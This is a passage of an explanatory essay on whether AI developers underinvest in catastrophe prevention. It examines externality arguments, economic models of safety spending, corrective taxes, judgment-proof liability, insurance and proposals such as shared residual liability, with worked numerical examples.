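# Do AI Developers Underinvest in Preventing Catastrophe? Externality Reasoning as Theory or as Induction

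## What is the externality argument about AI catastrophes?

According to the externality argument, companies that build artificial intelligence can be expected to spend too little on preventing disasters, because they pay for safety work themselves while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on others. Economists call such damage an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who neither chose the activity nor make or receive any payment for it. The argument concerns developers of general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models write text, program computers and do many other kinds of work.

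Versions of the argument appear in charity research, in papers by staff of AI companies and in the scientific reports that followed the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Their definitions of catastrophe differ. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of such an outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These figures are expert beliefs, because there are no frequencies to measure. Other writers mean human extinction by catastrophe, in which case the developer would be among the victims.

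### The basic vocabulary

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains externalities with a bakery whose noise harms its neighbours. A closer analogy to a catastrophe would be a baker whose ageing oven could burn down the street.

A fire would destroy the bakery, worth $200,000, and the neighbours' houses, worth $1.8 million. The baker's private loss would be $200,000, and the social loss, which includes the baker's, would be $2 million. A new oven costs $10,000 and would cut the chance of a fire from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth $2,000 to the baker and $20,000 to the street as a whole. A baker who considers only the private loss keeps the old oven. This is underinvestment in safety, which means spending less on reducing a risk than would minimise the total cost to everyone.

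People internalise a cost when they bear it themselves, so that it counts in their own decisions. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is one way to make this happen. If a court would make the baker pay for the neighbours' houses, the baker counts the full $2 million and the new oven is worth buying. But suppose the baker has only $100,000 in savings. After a fire the neighbours can collect only that, so the baker's private loss is at most $300,000. Cutting the risk of fire by one percentage point is then worth $3,000 to the baker, who keeps the old oven. Lawyers call such a baker judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award. Bounded liability is the wider term for any limit, from company law, statute or bankruptcy, on what a court can make a firm or its owners pay.

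According to the forum post, customers often don't correct this by shopping elsewhere, because a business that ignores its neighbours can charge less and no single purchase makes a noticeable difference to the street. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, uses the example of a car to distinguish harm to customers from harm to strangers. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A driver who learns that a car model has weak brakes can pay less for it or buy another, but a pedestrian has no purchase to withhold, so the harm to the pedestrian is an externality.

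### The argument in steps

1. A catastrophe from an AI system would mostly harm outsiders: people who do not own, work for or buy from the company that built it.
2. The developer's private loss would therefore be a small part of the social loss, unless something makes the developer pay for the rest.
3. Nothing makes the developer pay for all of it. Liability has limits, customers seldom punish harm to strangers, and governments do not charge for the risk.
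4. A developer adopts a safety measure only if the measure saves the developer more than it costs.
5. Some safety measures would cost more than they save the developer and less than they save everyone together, like the baker's new oven.
6. Developers will turn those measures down, and so will spend too little on preventing a catastrophe.

Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 are premises, and the other two follow from them. Writers rarely state step 5, but without it the developer would have nothing useful to neglect.

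The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expressed views close to step 1. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch leaves incentives misaligned. Because users are customers, however, only part of the harm is an externality in the strict sense. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list catastrophic risk alongside higher electricity bills for households near data centres, and examine taxes as a way to force companies to internalise such costs.

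For step 3, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage and Anthropic is worth $800 billion. If a court took the entire company, it would recover 16% of the damages. Once the company is insolvent, further damage costs it nothing more, and the same is true of the baker with $100,000 in savings. Ball's example assumes that the victims win their case, which they may not. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, current American law makes AI developers liable only when they skipped well-established precautions, and the burden of proof is on the plaintiffs.

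Step 4 assumes that companies seek only profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption, though they do not find it plausible, since companies consist of people who care what their products do. They keep it because it shows the worst case, and they warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling.

Many writers add competition to the argument. A developer that stops to run more tests may lose its lead to a rival that does not, so each has a reason to cut corners because the others might. Competition makes underinvestment worse, but the argument does not depend on it, because a developer with no rivals would still bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

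### Two ways of putting it

In 2024 Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, published *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, which introduced a 140-page report by its researcher Tom Barnes. According to the condensed version, AI companies stand to earn enormous profits while society at large bears the costs. Founders Pledge calls these costs negative externalities, "like those imposed on the public by chemical companies that pollute rivers", and also compares AI companies to large banks, whose failure can endanger a whole economy. The passage ends by citing "well-studied reasons to suspect they will underinvest" in safety, but it is unclear whether these reasons come from economic theory or from the histories of chemical companies and banks.

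In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short consensus paper with 24 authors, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) compare AI companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. They write that AI companies may be tempted to take the rewards of AI and leave society to deal with the consequences. They give no economic derivation, so the argument in that passage rests almost entirely on the comparison. The same paragraph also cites pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy, but as evidence that society needs governance to reduce risks and can use it effectively.

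Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who is first author of that paper, also chaired the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the externality argument without citing any past industry. Under the heading of market failures, it states that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It adds that companies may lack sufficient reason to reduce AI harms because many of them fall on third parties. Its one example is an AI system that helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, which harms the victim in ways that the cost of developing the product doesn't include. The report hedges its claim with "may" and applies it to AI harms in general, of which catastrophes are one kind.

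The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), argued from both theory and induction within a few paragraphs. It compared AI harms to pollution and tobacco, and cited economic theory and empirical studies for the claim that firms in certain highly competitive markets underinvest in safety. Its example was early commercial airlines, some of which cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares low. It acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and offered the studies from other fields as grounds for concern. For harms that arrive long after the decisions behind them, it called the empirical evidence scarce and relied on theory alone.

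Some versions of the argument do not rely on history. *Stress Externalities More in AI Safety Pitches*, another forum post, combines the logic of externalities with the claim that AI will have some large effect on the future, and concludes that society will by default underinvest in making that effect a good one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a mathematical model of one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In the model, the supplier may underinvest in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefits of its safety work. The derivation uses no evidence from past markets, though it concerns toxicity, misuse and misinformation rather than catastrophe.

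### Deduction, induction and analogy

These texts differ partly in style, since anyone can use a river as an example to make an abstract point vivid, but they also differ in the kind of reasoning they use.

The six steps above are a deduction, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. None of the steps refers to any industry other than AI.

An argument by analogy draws a conclusion about a new case from one or a few similar known cases. For example, chemical companies poisoned rivers when the harm fell on people downstream. Harm from AI would also fall on people outside the companies that build it, so AI companies will probably neglect safety too. The strength of the argument depends on how similar the cases are in relevant ways.

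Induction means inferring a general pattern from many observed cases and applying it to new ones. Someone might study chemicals, banking, tobacco, aviation and a dozen other markets, find that firms regularly took too little care where outsiders bore the harm, and expect AI developers to do the same. This inference requires AI development to belong to the class of markets the pattern covers, but not to resemble any single industry closely.

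The externality argument can be read in two ways. On the theory reading, it follows from general economic premises and needs no support from past markets, so the rivers and the banks are illustrations that could be deleted without loss. On the induction reading, the argument is credible only because similar markets have behaved as the theory predicts. Someone who takes this reading can accept that the six steps are valid, but denies that anyone would have good reason to believe the premises, above all the one about how companies decide what to spend, without having watched companies do it. The argument then depends on the market record, meaning the evidence on how firms in past markets behaved when harm fell on others, even where nobody mentions it.

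The choice between deduction and induction matters most to a listener who thinks AI is too unlike anything before it for the past to be a guide. Comparisons with river pollution are unlikely to persuade such a person. A factory's discharge goes on for years, a chemist can measure it, and the owner can live upstream. An AI catastrophe might be sudden, nobody has yet seen one, and developers might have nowhere safe to live. Each difference weakens the analogy, and enough of them also threaten the induction, because AI may then fall outside the class of markets to which the past pattern applies. The deduction is unaffected unless one of the differences gives the listener a reason to think a premise is false, for instance by suggesting that developers would bear much of the loss themselves.

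In a comment beneath Founders Pledge's announcement of its report on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett disputed the premise that most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders. If AI threatens everyone's existence, he argued, it also threatens the developers, so it is unclear whether rational and fully informed developers have any incentive to race dangerously. This objection does not depend on what Founders Pledge said about rivers or banks. Barnett saw ignorance as the main danger, because nobody can easily predict what wide deployment of AI will do over long periods. He added that an externality calls for a tax or something like it, while ignorance calls for research into AI's likely effects.

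Evidence from past markets also matters differently under the two readings. If historians showed that chemical companies had spent generously on safety even where their neighbours bore all the harm, this would count directly against the argument about AI on the induction reading. Someone who holds the theory reading would first ask which premise had failed in the chemical industry, and whether it also fails for AI. Askell and colleagues reason in this second way about drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already made established industries internalise more of the cost of their failures.

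## What does economic theory prove without any examples?

Askell and colleagues ask which premise has failed in the case of drug companies. This method works best when the premises are exact, and economists make them exact with a short piece of mathematics.

A developer spends s on safety, and the chance of a catastrophe, p(s), falls as s rises. If a catastrophe would cause the developer a private loss of L, its expected loss is p(s)L. For example, a 1% chance of losing $800 billion is an expected loss of $8 billion. The developer chooses s to minimize its expected total cost, s + p(s)L. Society would choose s to minimize s + p(s)D, which replaces the private loss with the social loss, D.

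### Why the developer never spends more than society would

Write s₁ for the developer's best choice and s₂ for society's. No other amount is cheaper for the developer than s₁, so

s₁ + p(s₁)L ≤ s₂ + p(s₂)L.

No other amount is cheaper for society than s₂, so

s₂ + p(s₂)D ≤ s₁ + p(s₁)D.

Add the two lines. The spending terms cancel, which leaves

(D − L) × [p(s₂) − p(s₁)] ≤ 0.

If D is larger than L, the term in square brackets cannot be positive, so society would never accept a higher risk than the developer does. Since more spending always means less risk, s₁ cannot be larger than s₂.

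The proof does not depend on the shape of p(s), but the result is stronger if the curve is smooth and the developer spends anything at all. The developer stops spending where one more dollar on safety would reduce its own expected loss by exactly one dollar. That dollar would reduce society's total expected loss by D/L dollars, which is more than one, so society would spend more.

Economists who study law have used this model for decades. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared the care an injurer would choose with the care that is best for society, which bears the full harm h. The injurer has assets y and faces a chance q that the victims sue, so after an accident it expects to pay q times the smaller of h and y. Shavell proved that the injurer takes less than the socially best care unless a lawsuit is certain and its assets cover the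 harm. In his numerical example, a party that could do $100,000 of harm should spend about $92 on care. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, it spends about $80, and the chance of an accident is more than three times as high.

### A worked example

The size of the shortfall depends on the shape of p(s). A convenient choice is p(s) = p₀ × e^(−ks), where p₀ is the chance of a catastrophe if the developer spends nothing, e is the constant 2.718..., and k measures how well safety spending works. With this curve, each extra billion dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, about 39% if k is 0.5 per $1 billion.

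An extra dollar of spending now saves the developer k × p₀ × L × e^(−ks) in expected losses. Setting this equal to one dollar and solving for s gives the developer's best spending:

s = ln(k × p₀ × L) / k,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Society's best spending has D in place of L. Subtracting one from the other gives a shortfall of ln(D/L)/k. Putting each amount back into p(s) gives the remaining risk, which is 1/(kL) when the developer decides and 1/(kD) when society does.

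Suppose that p₀ is 10%, k is 0.5 per $1 billion, L is $800 billion and D is $16 trillion. These numbers are illustrative, although $800 billion is also Anthropic's value in Dean Ball's example of a cyberattack.

| | Developer decides | Society decides |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that counts in the decision | $800 billion | $16 trillion |
| Safety spending | $7.4 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Remaining risk of catastrophe | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
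| Expected loss to everyone | $40 billion | $2 billion |
| Spending plus expected loss to everyone | $47.4 billion | $15.4 billion |

Another $6 billion of safety spending would cut total expected losses by $38 billion, but it would cut the developer's own expected losses by only $1.9 billion. A developer that counts only its own losses would therefore not spend the $6 billion.

The developer bears 5% of the loss but spends 55% as much on safety as society would. The first few billion spent remove so much risk that they pay for themselves even for a developer that bears little of the harm. But the remaining risk is 20 times what it would be if society chose the spending, which is the ratio of society's loss (D) to the developer's (L). Comparing safety budgets therefore makes the problem look smaller than comparing risks does.

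### How much depends on the curve

A curve with faster-diminishing returns gives a very different shortfall. Tsoy models everyday accidents with language models and assumes that they become rarer as a power of the amount of safety training data, following the regular pattern in which a model's errors shrink as its data grow. A simple curve of that family is p(s) = 10%/(1 + s), with s in billions of dollars. The first billion halves the risk, but the tenth removes only 9% of what remains. With the same L and D, the developer spends $7.9 billion, close to its budget in the first example, but the best amount for society is now $39 billion, so the shortfall grows from $6 billion to $31 billion.

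Some of the risk may also remain no matter how much is spent. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models this by adding an irreducible share of the risk to the exponential curve. If that share is half in the worked example, the developer and society each spend about $1.4 billion less, and the shortfall is still $6 billion. The remaining risk is 5.25% if the developer decides how much to spend and 5.01% if society does, so the developer's underinvestment accounts for very little of the danger.

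There may be no shortfall at all. If k × p₀ × D is 1 or less, the first dollar of safety spending saves society at most a dollar, so the best amount to spend is zero for both society and the developer. With a 10% risk and a $16 trillion loss, this happens if $1 billion cuts the risk by less than about 0.006 percentage points. The same would be true of the baker in the earlier example if no oven on the market were safer than the old one. Shavell excludes this case by assumption. Jones finds that it can arise when the risk of extinction is low and spending does little to reduce it.

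Between these extremes, society would spend a great deal and the developer nothing. Suppose safety work is 50 times less effective than in the first example, so k is 0.01 per $1 billion. The first dollar spent would then save society as a whole $16 but save the developer only 80 cents, so the developer spends nothing and the risk stays at 10%. Society would spend $277 billion to reduce it to about 0.6%. Weak safety methods can therefore lead to either no underinvestment or a very large amount of it.

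Jones calculates only s₂, what society should spend, while the externality argument also needs s₁. If the risk of extinction is 1% and half of it can be removed, his model supports spending 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk, even counting only the welfare of people alive today. He concludes that current spending is very likely too low. But his model has a single decision-maker who bears the whole loss, so it contains no externality. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made this point in his *Discussion* of the paper, asking whether private decisions are inefficient and what the externalities are.

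### How careful, and how often

So far the developer has chosen only its care level, which is how carefully it builds a system. It also chooses its activity level, which is how many systems it builds and how widely it releases them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that a rule can correct one choice and leave the other wrong. Under a negligence rule, courts make injurers pay only if they were careless. Injurers then take the socially best care to escape liability, but they engage in the activity too often because they ignore the harm they still cause when careful.

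In the worked example, a developer that spends the full $13.4 billion still leaves everyone with an expected loss of $2 billion. If a project would earn the developer $1 billion after safety costs, the developer goes ahead, and everyone together is worse off by about $1 billion. Shavell notes that the same problem affects any behaviour that courts find hard to include in their standard of care, such as research and development.

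### Pigou and the corrective tax

The British economist Arthur Pigou set out this idea in 1920 in *The Economics of Welfare*. He distinguished the private net product of an investment, which is what it yields to the investor, from the social net product, which is what it yields to everyone. As a rule, he wrote, business owners consider only the private net product. When the two differ, self-interest leads them to invest in the wrong places.

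One of his examples is much like safety spending. Factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables, dirties clothes and makes people pay for extra artificial light. An owner who spends money to prevent smoke benefits the town but isn't paid for it, so owners prevent too little smoke.

Pigou's reasoning is deductive in form. In an earlier chapter of *The Economics of Welfare*, he supposes, among other things, that the quantity of resources is fixed and that moving them between uses costs nothing. From these suppositions he derives the allocation that maximizes the national dividend, roughly the national income. He uses the smoke example later to show that private and social products do differ in particular trades, which no list of suppositions could establish.

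Pigou also proposed the standard remedy. When a tenant neglects a farm, the landlord can rewrite the lease, but the victims of smoke have no contract with the factory. He therefore suggested that the state could close the gap with "bounties and taxes". Economists now call such taxes corrective or Pigouvian.

In the worked example, the tax would equal the expected loss to outsiders, p(s) × (D − L). Adding it to the developer's own costs, s + p(s)L, gives s + p(s)D, the sum that society would minimise. A developer that kept spending $7.4 billion on safety would owe $38 billion in tax. If it spent $13.4 billion, it would owe $1.9 billion, so the extra $6 billion of safety work would save it about $36 billion in tax. A bounty that paid 95 cents of every safety dollar would also lead the developer to spend $13.4 billion.

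A tax of this kind has an advantage over lawsuits when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Shavell notes in his 2008 survey that the tax depends on expected harm, so the company doesn't need enough assets to pay for an actual catastrophe. The tax's weakness is that somebody has to estimate p(s) before anything has gone wrong, while a court can wait until it sees the damage.

### The priced liability wedge

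Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build their argument on the same structure in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They study companies that use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents are cheap to run, but people need time and experience to check their work, so a company has to decide how much to spend on verification.

In their model, harm comes from unchecked work that departs from what people wanted. The volume of this work is the amount of work agents do, times the share that goes unchecked, times the degree to which agents depart from human intentions. If agents do 1,000 units of work, 40% of it goes unchecked, and agents depart from human intentions by 10%, the volume is 40 units.

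The company minimises the cost of verification plus ℓ times this volume. Catalini and colleagues call ℓ the "priced liability wedge", meaning the cost the company faces for each unit of unverified failure through courts, insurance premiums or lost reputation. Verification spending takes the place of s, the volume of bad work takes the place of p(s), and ℓ takes the place of L. Despite its name, ℓ measures the harm the company pays for, not the gap between private and social loss.

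The results also match. The verification budget rises with ℓ and with the number of agents, and it falls as agents become better aligned. As ℓ approaches zero, the budget falls to the minimum feasible level. In a separate calculation, each company bears only a fraction of the social cost of its failures. Someone planning for society would set that fraction at 1, and companies verify too little at any lower value. In the worked example, the fraction is L/D, which equals 5%.

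Catalini and colleagues add an effect missing from the basic model. One company's verification work produces tools, precedents and knowledge that others can use, so the company pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. They also argue that this externality differs from pollution, because smoke is easy to tell apart from steel, while an agent's faulty work passes the tests and looks like good work until it fails. This difference doesn't affect the mathematics, but it makes a corrective tax harder to levy, since the tax office would have to find the harm first.

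The paper mentions thalidomide, the complex mortgage securities that preceded the 2008 crash and the failed hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, but its derivation does not depend on any of them. The paper's scope is narrower than the general argument about AI catastrophes, because it concerns companies that deploy agents and focuses mainly on harm that builds up across an economy and is discovered only later.

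*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the decision to release a system. Two developers race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the winner takes the larger share of its value. A regulator can require developers to set money aside beforehand, for instance in escrow, and forfeit it if they deploy an unsafe system. Each developer deploys once the value of the prize exceeds a threshold, which rises with the amount the developer would forfeit.

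Suppose that deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the loser of the race still gets 20% of the prize. A developer then deploys when the prize exceeds about $185 billion. A private liability of $500 billion raises that threshold to about $278 billion. The harm from the catastrophe does not affect the threshold, because a developer would suffer it even if it lost the race.

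### Four premises about the world

Each of these models implies that companies will take too little care if certain conditions hold. For this to apply to AI developers and catastrophes, four conditions must hold.

1. Much of the harm would fall on other people, and nobody would make the developer compensate them. In the model, this means that D is larger than L. The passage on market failures in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* supports this premise for AI harms in general. How large L would be for a real developer depends on courts, insurance, the company's assets and whether its owners would survive.

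2. Spending lowers the risk, and by enough to be worth the money to society. Otherwise the best amount is zero and there is nothing to neglect. Nobody has measured k for AI catastrophes. Lashkari doubted that the nature of the investment is as clear as it was in the Covid-19 pandemic, and noted that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A measure that works by slowing development costs the developer revenue as well as money for research.

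3. Developers respond to the costs they bear. Pigou asserted this of industrialists "in general" and offered no proof. The model also assumes that developers know p(s) and weigh a small chance of a huge loss by its expected value. In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell found that injurers who underestimate the danger take even less care, while those who overestimate it take more, sometimes more than is socially best.

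4. Nothing offsets the gap. A regulator, a tax or paying customers could push spending back up even if the first three premises hold. In Tsoy's main model, for example, the company that supplies a language model bears no liability or loss of reputation when it misbehaves. It still gains from making the model safer, because its fees depend on what the model is worth to the businesses that use it.

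A developer that overestimates the danger may still spend less on safety than society would choose. In the worked example, a developer that believed a catastrophe was certain without safety spending, when the true chance was 10%, would spend about $12 billion, while society would choose $13.4 billion. To spend that much, the developer would also have to be wrong about how well safety work performs.

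The conditional can be proved without examples from past markets. A reader could verify the two inequalities without knowing anything about pollution or bank failures, and no discovery about chemical companies could refute them. Applying the conditional to AI, however, requires all four premises to hold, and each is a claim about how particular people, laws and technologies behave. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only about 66% sure that all four hold. More algebra would not raise that figure, but evidence about developers, courts and safety research could.

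## How much of a catastrophe's cost would its developer bear?

The first of the four premises is that the developer's private loss would be much smaller than the social loss. How much smaller depends on the size of the catastrophe. A large developer could probably pay for an accident that did $20 billion of damage, if a court found it liable. If a disaster cost $16 trillion, a developer worth $800 billion could pay at most 5% of it. If everyone died, then on the assumptions set out below, the developer's loss would be roughly a thousandth of one percent of the total.

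### Why damages beyond a firm's assets do not deter it

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard analysis of cases like that of the baker with $100,000 in savings. In its example, someone with $30,000 in assets causes $100,000 of harm, and the $70,000 they cannot pay does not affect their decisions.

Shavell concluded that firms in this position will take part in dangerous activities too often and take too little care when they do. In one of his examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose, and may then spend too little on safety. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes even if it was not careless, firms with very few assets take no care at all.

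A negligence rule reduces the shortfall in care, because escaping liability can be worthwhile even for a firm that could pay only part of the damages, but the size of the reduction depends on the case. Suppose the court in the previous section's worked example sets the standard of care at $13.4 billion, the amount society would choose. The developer could spend that much and owe nothing, but it would be cheaper to spend $7.4 billion and accept a 0.25% chance of losing its $800 billion, for an expected total cost of $9.4 billion. The developer would need about $5.9 trillion at stake, more than seven times what it has, before it preferred to meet the standard.

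Insurance could make the firm pay for the whole risk in advance, through its premiums, but a firm that could not pay the damages has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell proved that a firm in this position buys no insurance if it cares only about its average return. A law can force it to buy some. An insurer that can check precautions will then charge careful firms less, which gives them a reason to be careful. If the insurer can't check, a fully insured firm has no reason to take any care.

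### Why the effect on care is less simple than it looks

Later economists found cases in which a judgment-proof firm takes enough care, or even too much. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes one that T. Randolph Beard discovered. If an accident bankrupts the firm, it loses all its remaining money, so it would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway. With a 50% chance of an accident, a dollar of care therefore costs the firm only 50 cents on average, and it may take too much care. But Shavell notes that this effect weakens as harm becomes less likely. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.25%, a dollar of care costs the firm 99.75 cents on average.

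Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reject Beard's result for companies that act in their shareholders' interest. Such a company would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it in the business for victims to seize, so each dollar spent on safety would be a dollar less for shareholders.

They also argue that companies deliberately make themselves judgment-proof. In 1990 the US Oil Pollution Act effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, and some shipping companies prepared to split their fleets into companies that owned one ship each. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The figures don't show how much of this rise the law caused, because they start ten years before it passed. An AI company could do the same by moving its riskiest projects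 into a subsidiary with few assets. The company's market value would then overstate what it stood to lose, unless courts were willing to hold the parent company liable.

How much care a firm takes also depends on what its precautions do. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, distinguish measures that make an accident less likely, such as a ship's navigation equipment, from measures that make it less harmful, such as lifeboats. If a firm can only reduce the chance of an accident, it takes too little care, as in Shavell's model. If it can only reduce the harm, it takes either the best amount of care or none, because once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, reducing it saves the firm nothing unless the harm falls below what the firm can pay. A shipowner who can do both may leave out the lifeboats and spend too much on navigation,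 because each wreck costs the owner more without lifeboats.

Suppose an AI developer worth $800 billion could pay for an emergency plan that would halve the damage from a $16 trillion catastrophe. If the catastrophe happened, the plan would save society as a whole $8 trillion but save the developer nothing, because it would lose its $800 billion either way. So on this theory, developers have the weakest incentive to pay for measures that limit the damage after something has gone wrong.

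According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money rather than effort, which reverses Shavell's ranking of the two rules. Bankruptcy also costs a company's owners their future profits, as well as their current assets. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews a model of this by economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. If lawsuits are the main threat to a company's survival, it may take more care than society would choose. If the main threat is poor profits, it takes even less care than the simple judgment-proof model predicts, because safety spending makes bankruptcy more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second group, since they lose money quickly and fear falling behind their rivals more than they fear a rare disaster.

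For a rare catastrophe, then, Beard's exception hardly matters, and the survival motive could push care in either direction.

### Could today's developers pay?

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no single AI company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. For scale, he cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He considers this inability to pay, known as the judgment-proof problem, one of three main reasons why AI companies underinvest in safety, along with the race between them and slow regulation.

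Trout asks whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading developers. Trout chose that sum because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, not as an estimate of the damage an AI catastrophe would do. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and the outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors were willing to put in more money.

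Trout's company valuations date from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. In Dean Ball's more recent example, it is worth $800 billion. The table shows the largest share of damages victims could recover if a court could seize a company's entire market value. Trout puts the four largest companies in the low trillions, so the last column uses $3 trillion.

| Damage | Company worth $60 billion | Company worth $800 billion | Company worth $3 trillion |
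|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Trout's test) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19 in the United States) | 0.4% | 5% | 19% |

Friedman and Trout therefore disagree less than they appear to, because they have disasters of different sizes in mind. Trout's $20 billion is below the $100 billion financial threshold for a catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues gave the experts they surveyed. None of these companies could pay most of the damages from a disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

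The percentages are also upper limits. Much of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms and staff, and Trout points out that California does not enforce the clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. A court that seized the company might find the staff gone. A catastrophe would probably also destroy much of the company's market value before any judgment. Insurance would add little, because existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Governments also cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail, and a company that expects a rescue has even less to lose.

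Trout concludes that, at least for the largest companies, other distortions matter at least as much as insolvency. These include the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, the damage that one company's disaster would do to the whole industry's reputation, and overconfident founders. As support, Trout offers a gut feeling that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This intuition concerns two people and sums far smaller than the losses in the externality argument.

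Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, although the research had other funders. Trout recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, and mostly emphasises distortions that he argues insurers could correct. But the finding about insolvency contradicts his earlier papers and weakens the usual case for compulsory insurance.

If Trout is right, the externality argument is weaker for accidents that large companies can pay for, but its conclusion may still hold. Two of the distortions on the list, copied research and damaged reputation, are themselves externalities, because rivals do not pay for the research they copy and are not compensated for the reputational damage they suffer. Developers could therefore spend too little on safety even if they had to pay their victims in full.

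Friedman proposes that when the company responsible for a catastrophe cannot pay for all the damage, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the associations that cover the debts of failed insurers in American states. Riskier companies would pay a larger share. Because every company would be liable for its rivals' disasters, each would have a reason to monitor the others and to share tools that make AI systems safer.

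If one of five developers, each worth $800 billion, caused a catastrophe that did $16 trillion of damage, victims could recover at most $4 trillion under the scheme, or 25% of the damage instead of 5%. The responsible company would lose no more than it does now, so the scheme works mainly by changing the incentives of the other four. If the five could agree on how much each should spend on safety, they would take the full $4 trillion loss into account. In the worked example, a developer would then spend $10.6 billion instead of $7.4 billion, and the risk would fall from 0.25% to 0.05%, still above the 0.0125% that would be best for society.

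The scheme's way of measuring riskiness could weaken it. Friedman suggests using computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These reflect a developer's size more than its care, so a company that spent more on safety without shrinking would not reduce its share. He also acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

### Why charging for the damage may not be enough

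A developer that could pay for any catastrophe and was certain to be sued might still take too much risk, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025). The paper models a single developer that sells an AI system to identical households. The developer can release the system to a small group first and use the results to decide whether to release it to everyone.

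One policy they examine is to charge the developer afterwards for all the harm its system has done to households. This works perfectly if the developer and the rest of society hold the same beliefs about the risks, but fails if the developer is more optimistic.

For example, suppose that releasing a system is worth $50 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $16 trillion. Society thinks the chance is 1%, so it expects a loss of $160 billion and would not release the system. The developer thinks the chance is 0.1%, so it expects a loss of $16 billion and releases the system, although it knows it would have to pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

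Guerreiro and colleagues offer no evidence for their assumption that developers are the more optimistic side, though Trout's point about overconfident founders would support it. If developers were the more pessimistic side, the same charge would make them too cautious.

A regulator could instead levy a corrective tax in advance, based on the harm it expects. But to get the developer's decisions exactly right, the regulator would also have to know what the developer believes. In the model, optimistic developers pay more tax, so developers would pretend to be pessimistic. If the regulator ignores their beliefs, optimistic developers may run initial trials that are too large, because they expect good news.

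Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer direct regulation, in which the regulator limits the size of the first trial, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society, but they assume that the developer can reverse the first release. The trial itself might start a catastrophe that is impossible to reverse.

### What if the developers would die too?

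So far, developers have lost money while other people suffered the harm. Matthew Barnett's objection to Founders Pledge was that human extinction would kill the developers too.

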